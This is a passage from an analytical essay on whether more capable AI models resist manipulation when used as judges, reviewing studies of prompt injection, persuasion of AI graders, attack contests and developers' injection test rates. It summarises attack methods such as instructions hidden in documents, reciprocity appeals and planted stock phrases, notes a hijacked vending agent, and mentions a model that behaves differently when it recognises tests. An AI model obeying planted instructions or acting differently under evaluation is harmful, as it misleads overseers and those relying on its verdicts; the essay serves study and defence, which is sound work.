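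This is the best experimental support so far for the optimists' long-term hope, but it relies on extending a trend well past the largest model in the experiment and assumes that neither attackers nor defenders find a better method. Howe and colleagues note that defenders could benefit from existing ways of generating training attacks that use less compute. The trend was less favourable to defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training. A 2% success rate is also not very safe, because if 1,000 applicants each made one such attack on a grant judge, about 20 would succeed.

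The projection leaves out one advantage for defenders. A developer does adversarial training once, but in these experiments the attacker had to find a new string for each text. A trick that worked on every application would remove that advantage.

Small models are useful here because researchers can train dozens of them and attack each one thousands of times. But experiments on small models can't show what happens if some protective ability, such as recognizing attempts at manipulation, appears only in much larger models. Attacks that use strings of odd tokens also provide little evidence about how models respond to a forged letter or a persuasive summary.

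### More time to think

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and doing more of this often improves their results in mathematics and other hard tasks. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that longer reasoning also made two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack in many settings. The main exception was harmful requests, where it helped little.

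Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, complained that OpenAI had been vague about how it lengthened the reasoning, and checked the result on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set limits on the reasoning, ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they cut it off and asked for a final answer, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

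Longer reasoning also improved resistance to prompt injection. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of the planted instructions when it had 100 tokens to think and about 75% when it had 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to prompts that explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions in the data, since longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to notice and apply that rule.

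Wu and colleagues found no such gain for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however much reasoning it did. They suggest that these requests are often ambiguous, so more reasoning doesn't settle whether to refuse. That may be a bad sign for a judge of research, because more reasoning could help it apply a clear rule such as "ignore commands in the application" but might do little to settle whether a confident rebuttal deserves a higher score.

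The gain reversed when Wu and colleagues looked at the reasoning instead of the final answer. A model may write down a secret while deciding not to reveal it, and users can see the reasoning of most open models and of some companies' models. The risk grows with the length of the reasoning, just as it does with repeated attacks. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of revealing something secret, a chain of 100 tokens would do so about 1% of the time and a chain of 16,000 about 80% of the time.

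The experiments followed the same pattern. For one 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek's R1, the share of prompt injections that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose.

That fall is less serious than it sounds, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who plants a command usually wants to change the model's answer and doesn't care whether the command shows up in its reasoning. The danger is greater when the reasoning contains valuable information. For example, a grant judge might work through confidential reviews in its reasoning, and a funder that published that reasoning for transparency would expose them.

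Hiding the reasoning solves only part of this. Many models can now use tools while they reason, so a planted command could do harm before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models, which had no real tools, that they could call outside software as they reasoned. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. Entrants in a public contest also got each of OpenAI's two models to reveal its hidden reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

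Wu and colleagues mostly used standard sets of attacks and didn't design new ones to exploit long reasoning, so their results show that extra thinking helps against known attacks. It is less certain whether it helps as much against an attacker who adapts. The Go experiments are only moderately encouraging, because KataGo became harder to beat when it searched for far longer but still lost most of its games.

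### Misleading examples

A theoretical result supports the claim that capability brings robustness more directly. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For example, a funder might show its judge ten past applications with their scores and ask it to score the next one in the same way. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied what happens when an adversary shifts the task away from the one the model expects.

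They proved a limit on the damage for a very simple transformer, with one layer and a linear version of the mechanism that relates parts of the prompt to each other. Let ρ be the size of the shift, m the model's capacity, N the number of examples and d the number of variables in the task. Then, apart from a small remainder that shrinks as N grows,

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

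where C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. More capacity shrinks the first penalty, and more examples shrink the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest shift a model can safely tolerate grows in proportion to √m, so that tolerating twice the shift takes four times the capacity.

With a fixed number of examples, this growth has a limit because the second penalty doesn't depend on m. Suppose C₁√d is 1, C₂ is 1/2, there are 16 examples, and the funder will accept 0.5 of extra error. Ignoring the remainder, raising m from 4 to 16 increases the guaranteed safe shift from 0.83 to 1.24, and raising it to 64 gives 1.56. The guarantee never exceeds 2, however large m is. Even in this simple model, capacity alone doesn't protect against an attacker who can shift the task far enough.

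Zhang and colleagues also ran a rougher test on 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model examples with some of the labels reversed and measured what share of the labels could be wrong before its accuracy fell to 70%. With eight examples, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters tolerated about 44%, 51% and 59% wrong labels. With four examples, the 3-billion model did slightly better than the 7-billion one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's greater number of layers.

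A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong must be using prior knowledge of the task. Such knowledge is one way capability can protect a judge. A grant judge that could tell good science from bad would be harder to mislead with a few planted examples of "excellent" applications.

Across all 21 models, accuracy on clean examples correlated at 0.90 with tolerance of wrong labels. Part of this correlation comes from how tolerance was measured, because a model that scores below 70% with correct labels has no room to lose accuracy. The test also reversed a share of the labels without selecting the most harmful reversals, so it is closer to a test of how well a model copes with careless mistakes than of how well it resists someone trying to fool it.

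## Experiments with AI systems as judges

Labelling film reviews is much simpler than the work of a court or a grant office, but researchers have also given AI models legal cases, research proposals and written answers to judge. Some experiments measure how well a model judges when nobody interferes, and others measure how much someone with a stake in the verdict can influence it.

### Two legal cases

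In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had already decided in experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The case closely followed a real appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

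The experimenters gave some participants an earlier ruling that favoured upholding the conviction and gave the rest one that favoured reversing it. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. A judge who follows the law should consider the earlier ruling, even though it wasn't binding, and ignore the defendant's character.

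GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table gives the approximate share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| | Precedent favours conviction | Precedent favours reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

Sympathy had a large effect on the judges and no significant effect on GPT-4o or the students. The judges seemed to go against precedent, but only about eight of them saw each version of the case, so that may be chance. GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the students. It upheld most convictions even when precedent favored reversal, perhaps because it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold the verdict.

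Nobody, including the judges, mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a person checking their opinions would have seen no sign of its influence. A funder that relies on its AI judge's explanations could have the same problem. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said it isn't clear whether the reasons an AI gives actually produced its decision.

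Whether sympathy affected GPT-4o's answers depended partly on the role it was given. Posner and Saran told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, but it still showed no significant sympathy effect. When they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character did affect its answers.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the exercise with a more ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash sues the driver, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

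Some participants imagined sitting in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They always put the accident in one state and the homes in another, so the same crash called for opposite answers in Wyoming and South Dakota. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

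GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while 52% of the judges did. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. By the 3/n rule, 200 runs without an error put GPT-5's error rate on these eight versions of the case below about 1.5%. The runs are much weaker evidence about other cases, because one model read nearly the same file each time.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, as though it applied the home state's law whatever the rule was.

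### Whether stricter judging is better

The judges' departures from the expected answer had a pattern, even though their 52% was close to chance. Only 31% of them applied the damages cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. The file described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and Posner and Saran suspect that some judges wanted her to receive full compensation. The judges avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's fixed rule, which fits this explanation.

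Some of these departures may not have been errors. Posner and Saran think that South Dakota's standard allows judges to choose the state where the accident happened, and they quote a judge who gave sensible reasons for doing so. Other judges may have made a mistake, such as mixing up which state the passenger lived in.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's strictness makes it a worse judge. They reason that it decided much as law students do, and few people would want students to replace professional judges. This argument is weak. GPT-4o resembled the students in how it responded to precedent and sympathy, but that doesn't mean it shares their inexperience in other respects. It also isn't obvious that experienced judges are valuable partly because they let a defendant's personality affect the verdict.

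Their better argument is that laws are incomplete, so a judge who can depart from a rule can avoid an absurd or cruel result that its writers didn't foresee. But departures can also defeat a law's purpose. New York judges were supposed to decide bail only on the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that using a program to predict the risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Researchers could compare outcomes in the bail study, but no similar comparison can settle which state's law should have applied to the crash victim.

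A much larger comparison suggests that AI models follow their instructions rigidly. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 50,000 decisions from three AI models, laypeople and legal professionals. People balanced the rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Someone who could change that instruction, for example by prompt injection, might therefore change the verdict in every case where law and justice conflict, though Katz and Zamir didn't test this.

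The models also varied much less than people did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found something similar in criminal sentencing, where every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, but staying close to an average is fairly easy. Suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and six years. The average is four years, and the judges' sentences are off from it by a mean of 1.3 years. A model that always gives five years is off by one. If all three judges are too harsh, so is the model, and this measure can't detect that.

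### Judging research proposals

A grant judge has no rule as clear as Wyoming's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test of its work. It measures how often AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

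Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. This estimate is rough because no other researcher had scored both proposals in many of the pairs, so Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people. Where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

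The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the worst agreed on 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. No other model did clearly better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long practical tasks.

These results show that skill at other tasks had not brought the models much closer to expert opinion. They don't show that the models chose worse projects, because the test measures agreement with researchers, not how the research turned out. More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, but it didn't consistently help the other models.

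A dishonest applicant could exploit some of the models' mistakes. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question. The models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An AI grant judge that did the same might overrate an application that merely echoes the wording of the funder's call.

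Good writing can also hide bad reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave AI models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and their answers averaged below 40% for substance. One of the human judges who marked them said such an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." When another AI model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human ones. The models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better on the exam.

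### Swaying an AI grader

It is hard to say how much an argument should move a judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that judges are bad if they never change their minds or if they always agree with whoever spoke last. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by using questions with known answers, such as maths problems, because a wrong solution is still wrong however persuasively its author presents it.

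*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) did this with four AI graders and six sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. It added several kinds of persuasive wording to the answers, and none of the graders resisted them all. Appeals to reciprocity, the idea that one good turn deserves another, raised the average score in 23 of the 24 combinations of grader and question set. If the wording had no effect, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of at least 23 rises would be

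(24 + 1) / 2^24 ≈ 1.5 in a million.

The 24 results share graders and question sets, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation for them. The count shows how often the wording helped, not how much. A small rise in score would matter little in a classroom but could move an application past a funding cutoff.

Text can sway an AI judge without being manipulative. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on answers to questions about images, changing only the accompanying text and keeping the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations moved the verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A filter for flattery or pressure would therefore miss much of the problem, since honest applicants also explain why their projects are good.

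That study also distinguishes between explanations that make a judge more lenient and explanations that make it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and adding explanations raises these figures to 97% and 40%. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the grader has become more lenient but can still tell right from wrong as well as before. The developer could correct this by raising the passing score, but the grader would then reject more right answers that lack an explanation. If the explanations instead made right and wrong answers look more alike to the grader, no change in the passing score would restore the lost accuracy.

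An attacker may not need to tailor the text to the answer. The same paper describes earlier work by Raina and colleagues, in which stock phrases unrelated to the content raised scores regardless of the answer's quality. Other researchers found that an answer's length, its position and a note about its source can bias AI judges.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack and eight defences on AI judges. Some attacks often succeeded, especially those that combined several methods. No defence offered an ideal balance of robustness, ordinary usefulness and cost. A judge's robustness also depended on the model and on how the developer worded its instructions. The study found previously unreported weaknesses in a judge that the Chinese company Alibaba was already offering on its PAI platform.

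Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested attackers who could search for a weak point in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. The targets were programs that rank search results and reward models, which score another AI's answers during its training. Both are examples of the helpers that worried FAR.AI. Most of the attacks on reward models took an answer that people had rejected and edited it until it scored higher than the one people had preferred. The search could try 256 versions at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. Tamber and colleagues found that testing with a smaller search could make a model look more robust than it was.

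The researchers also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers and counted the manipulation as successful if the score rose at all. This is a fair test of a judge because a random sentence from an encyclopedia gives no reason to rate an answer higher.

Adversarial training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training against several kinds together worked better, sometimes even against an attack for which a more specialized defence existed. It also improved the models' ordinary performance, so robustness doesn't always bring the loss of performance that FAR.AI described for image programs. When a reward model was trained this way, the AI it trained had more difficulty exploiting it and turned out better as a result. This is some of the best evidence that developers can strengthen a weak helper before its mistakes spread to the main system.

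### Whether better judges were harder to sway

A few experiments tried the same influence on people and on AI models of different ages. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases from an earlier study of people, and changed the order of the evidence. The order shouldn't matter. If the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, one piece of evidence multiplies them by four and another halves them, then

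1 × 4 × ½ = 1 × ½ × 4 = 2.

The odds of guilt end at 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, whatever order the evidence comes in. Yet people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reports that the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o but didn't disappear. Rewriting the prompt according to current advice did not reliably remove it.

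Posner and Saran tested several of the same models in both of their experiments, which allows a similar comparison. The table shows how often each model followed the expected law in the car crash case and whether sympathy affected its verdicts in the war crimes case. The two experiments used different groups of federal judges.

| Judge | Followed the expected law in the crash case | Affected by sympathy in the war crimes case |
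|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | In one of two tests, and against the sympathetic defendant |
| GPT-4o | 90% | No |
| o4-mini | 79% | No |
| Federal judges | 52% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | In one of two tests |

The two models that followed the law least were also the only ones that favoured the sympathetic defendant. This fits the optimists' view, but six models is a small sample, and none responded to sympathy in the crash case. GPT-4o and o4-mini worked from summaries of the longest documents in the war crimes case. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries left out clues to the defendant's character. That seems unlikely for GPT-4o, since they say the clues were only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

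*TASTE* provides another hint. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability that one was better by as much as 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues found that models with smaller changes tended to agree more with the researchers. But nearly all the models scored close to chance, so the comparison is between slightly better and slightly worse judges.

In all three comparisons, the experimenters tested an influence they had fixed in advance, such as a defendant's life story or the order of two documents. An adaptive attacker would keep changing it until a version worked. Tamber and colleagues found that a model can look more robust than it is when attackers get few attempts, so these comparisons may make the better judges seem harder to sway than they are. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* also cites work by Tu and colleagues showing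 that fluent reasoning can mislead even strong judges.

None of these studies show whether people would do better against a search of this kind. Each federal judge decided only one version of one case, and no one tested 131,000 versions of a legal brief on them.

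## Attack competitions and developers' own tests

People routinely test AI systems with far more attempts at manipulation than anyone could make on a federal judge, who could never be shown 131,000 versions of a brief. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email or spending money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) analyses the results.

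A contest like this is closer to real conditions than a laboratory study because many attackers are trying to win, most targets are models that companies have released, and the tasks resemble office work. But the models may differ in size, training data, safety training and filters all at once, and the contest doesn't control for these differences. It can therefore show that one model is harder to trick than another, but not why.

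### The 2025 competition

The entrants attacked 22 models from eight developers in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which model they faced. In one scenario, they tried to get an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. They saw immediately whether an attack had worked and could revise it. AI graders ruled on each attempt and human experts heard appeals, so the count of successes depends partly on AI judges.

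More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Because there were so many attempts, every model failed at least once on every behaviour the contest targeted. The success rate per session was 12.7% overall, 5.7% when attackers addressed the agent directly, and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, as the dishonest grant applicant does.

Zou and colleagues then made 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, a fixed test for any model. A single attack produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks produced nearly all of them in most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest.

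Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with little changed except the request, produced 58% of the forbidden behaviours in one of Google's models and 33% in models from two other companies.

Zou and colleagues tested whether more capable models were safer by comparing each model's vulnerability with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were somewhat less vulnerable, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on ordinary tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, differed greatly in robustness despite having similar capabilities. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped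 o3-mini.

This weak link is some evidence against the view that models become more robust as they become more capable. It doesn't prove that capability has no effect, because differences between the developers' training methods could hide one.

Two jailbreaking contests give some idea of how much those methods matter. AI Frontiers describes a championship in late 2024 where entrants broke 23 of 25 models. The other two were heavily defended prototypes with "circuit breakers", which detect internal patterns that lead to harmful output and interrupt them. The result deserves some caution because Gray Swan both built the prototypes and ran the championship, and one of its co-founders co-wrote the article.

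In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a set of filters around Claude. The filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, and people had spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak. After five days, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at several laboratories, used adaptive attackers to break most of the published defences it tested.

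### Repeated attempts in July 2026

By 2026, the benchmark from the agent contest had become too easy for some models. Anthropic stopped reporting it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark that builds on a later public competition (Dziemian et al., 2026) and adds 28 new scenarios. Each new scenario contains a hidden instruction meant to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

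Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, were 3.1% and 20.0%. Muse Spark had the lowest 15-attempt rate of any model from outside Anthropic, at 16.5%.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes that attempts are independent, predicts higher figures than these. The table compares the predicted and measured rates. It includes an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

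| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but successes cluster in a few weak spots. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 at operating a computer through its screen, as a person would. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If the successes had fallen at random, around nine scenarios would have had at least one.

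Similar bunching would explain Sol's figures. Suppose attacks work 14% of the time in 22% of cases and never in the others. The success rate for one attempt is then

0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 3.1%,

and for 15 attempts it is

0.22 × (1 − 0.86^15) ≈ 20%.

Extra attempts help less than the formula predicts because the attacker soon breaks most of the cases that can be broken and wastes the remaining attempts on cases that can't. But an attacker who knows which scenario is weak can target it and succeed more often than the average rate. In the one weak scenario for Opus 5, ten independent attempts at 7.5% each would have about a 54% chance of at least one success.

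The comparison between companies has faults that could favor either Claude or its rivals. Anthropic published the comparison and helped build the benchmark, but it tested Claude without extra safeguards and tested rival models through public services that may have had some. The attacks came from a benchmark from early 2026, so nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or Sol. A determined attacker would probably do better against either model.

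### Scale or targeted training

Opus 5 and Sol were both among the leading models that summer, but attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol within 15 attempts. General capability can't easily explain so large a gap between such similar models. Greater capability also did little to lower the rate from one OpenAI release to the next, since the rate for GPT-5.5 had been 20.8%.

Within the GPT-5.6 family, though, the most capable model, Sol, did best. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. If OpenAI trained all three in much the same way, this is fair evidence that capability helps. Sol's rate is about half of Luna's, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's.

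In OpenAI's own tests, the three models ranked in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that hidden instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI had strengthened GPT-5.6 using attacks from GPT-Red, an AI it trained to find them. Perhaps this made all three models about equally resistant to familiar kinds of attack, while Sol coped better with the unfamiliar ones from Gray Swan. That would fit the controlled tests of model size, where larger models were better at applying adversarial training to new attacks.

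Targeted training can make a particular trick much less effective. A trick that imitates a model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. But GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office, and got it to offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

Anthropic's models allow a closer comparison because one company trained them all. The table gives attack success rates from the Opus 5 system card for models that reason before acting and have no extra safeguards. The first column of figures is for 15 attempts, and the rest are for single attempts.

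| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the least capable of the newer models here, and Anthropic's system card also ranks it below recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment. Yet it resisted attacks best in coding and in the browser. Browser attacks worked about 30 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it had the best score yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. A funder who looked only at that score would have had no warning of the browser results.

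A newer model isn't always safer. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 5.9% in the browser for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, which suggests that the later model was about five times as easy to hijack there. Reasoning before acting lowered Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.4% to 7.0% but raised its rate in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

Targeted training is the most likely explanation for this uneven pattern. If general capability were the main cause, Mythos 5 should have beaten Sonnet 5 in nearly every test. However, the figures don't isolate the effect of training. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in all four tests, but it was also the more capable model, so its gains could have come from either training or general capability.

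Comparing rates from different dates is even riskier, because the tests change. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. The newer Opus 4.8 failed 7% of the time in the July coding test, probably because the attacks or scenarios had become harder. The automated attacker in the July test had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. An attacker who practised directly on Opus 5 might well find more weaknesses.

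Anthropic points out that its tests also favour attackers by letting them practise on the exact test scenarios and make many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its AI and risks detection with every try. This is a reasonable point about an AI that handles a company's private email. It applies less to a funder that publishes its criteria and uses a commercial model, because an applicant can build a fairly good imitation of the judge to practise on privately.

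### Results since September 2026

Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more capable than Opus 5 and more resistant to prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document but had a new weakness to malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model became more resistant to injections in web pages and tools but less resistant to those in text that users paste in themselves.

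A programme officer at a grant office who pastes an application into the chat window may get less protection than one who has the AI open the file, even though the words are the same. This is probably because pasted text arrives as part of the user's own message, and developers train models to do what users ask.

Large gains evidently aren't limited to the most capable models. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model for quick and repetitive work, had become much better at ignoring hidden commands.

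According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, so 2.87% of hidden instructions worked. If OpenAI kept its test the same, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by only about a quarter from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, while that of direct attacks fell from 0.05% to 0.01%.

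OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. They were the company's most capable yet at cybersecurity tasks, but OpenAI found that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This shows that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak. It doesn't show that the models also became easier to hijack through documents, because jailbreaks and injections need different defences.

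GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model becomes more suspicious when it thinks it is being tested, it will resist more attacks in tests than in ordinary use. Developers would then need to compare their test results with results from attacks on deployed systems.

### Extra safeguards

The rates for a bare model can overstate the danger, because companies often add other protections. Anthropic's strongest protections for browser use consist of programs that check what the model reads for planted instructions and another program that blocks dangerous actions. With these protections, all 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 failed in each of two tests, one with reasoning and one without. The attempts covered only 129 scenarios, and successful attacks tend to cluster in the same scenarios, so it is safer to count each scenario as one trial. By the 3/n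 rule, attackers might still be able to break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently. It is hard to tell from its figures whether the layers fail independently, but they show that one layer can help one model much more than another. In the coding test, the programs that inspect incoming material cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. For Mythos 5, they cut it only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Some of this difference is chance, since each figure represents a few dozen successes at most. Another possible reason is that the attacks that get past a strong model are also the hardest for a filter to detect.

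### A million hostile documents

Even a low success rate produces many successes if a system reads enough hostile material. At the benchmark's rate for single attempts, a million hostile documents would produce an expected

1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000

successes against Opus 5 and 31,000 against GPT-5.6 Sol. At the rate in OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Sol would follow about 28,700 hidden instructions.

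This calculation doesn't require the attempts to be independent, because bunching changes how much the total varies but not its average. If the million documents contained a million different attacks, the total for Opus 5 would probably be close to 2,000. If they were all copies of one attack, the total might be almost nothing or several hundred thousand, depending on whether the model was vulnerable to it. Copying an attack also takes little effort. Anthropic notes that one instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page.

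The benchmark's attacks had already worked on several models, so the average hostile document is probably less effective, though a skilled attacker who adapts to one model could do better. The number of hostile documents matters just as much. At Opus 5's rate, a funder that received 100 hostile applications a year would expect one successful attack every five years, which most funders would accept. But that rate is for attacks that trick an agent into deleting files or sending money. Raising a grant score from six to eight may be much easier, and neither Gray Swan's benchmark nor Anthropic's safeguards would register it as an attack.

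## Cases from systems in use

An applicant who persuades a funder's AI to add two points to their application's score has no reason to tell anyone, and the funder may never notice. In most incidents that become public, the attacker wanted attention or somebody was already looking for trouble. These cases can prove that a kind of manipulation works outside the laboratory and show how people discovered it, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common. If newspapers report twice as many incidents this year as last, AI systems may have become easier to fool, or companies may be using twice as many of them.

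### A shop that gave away its stock

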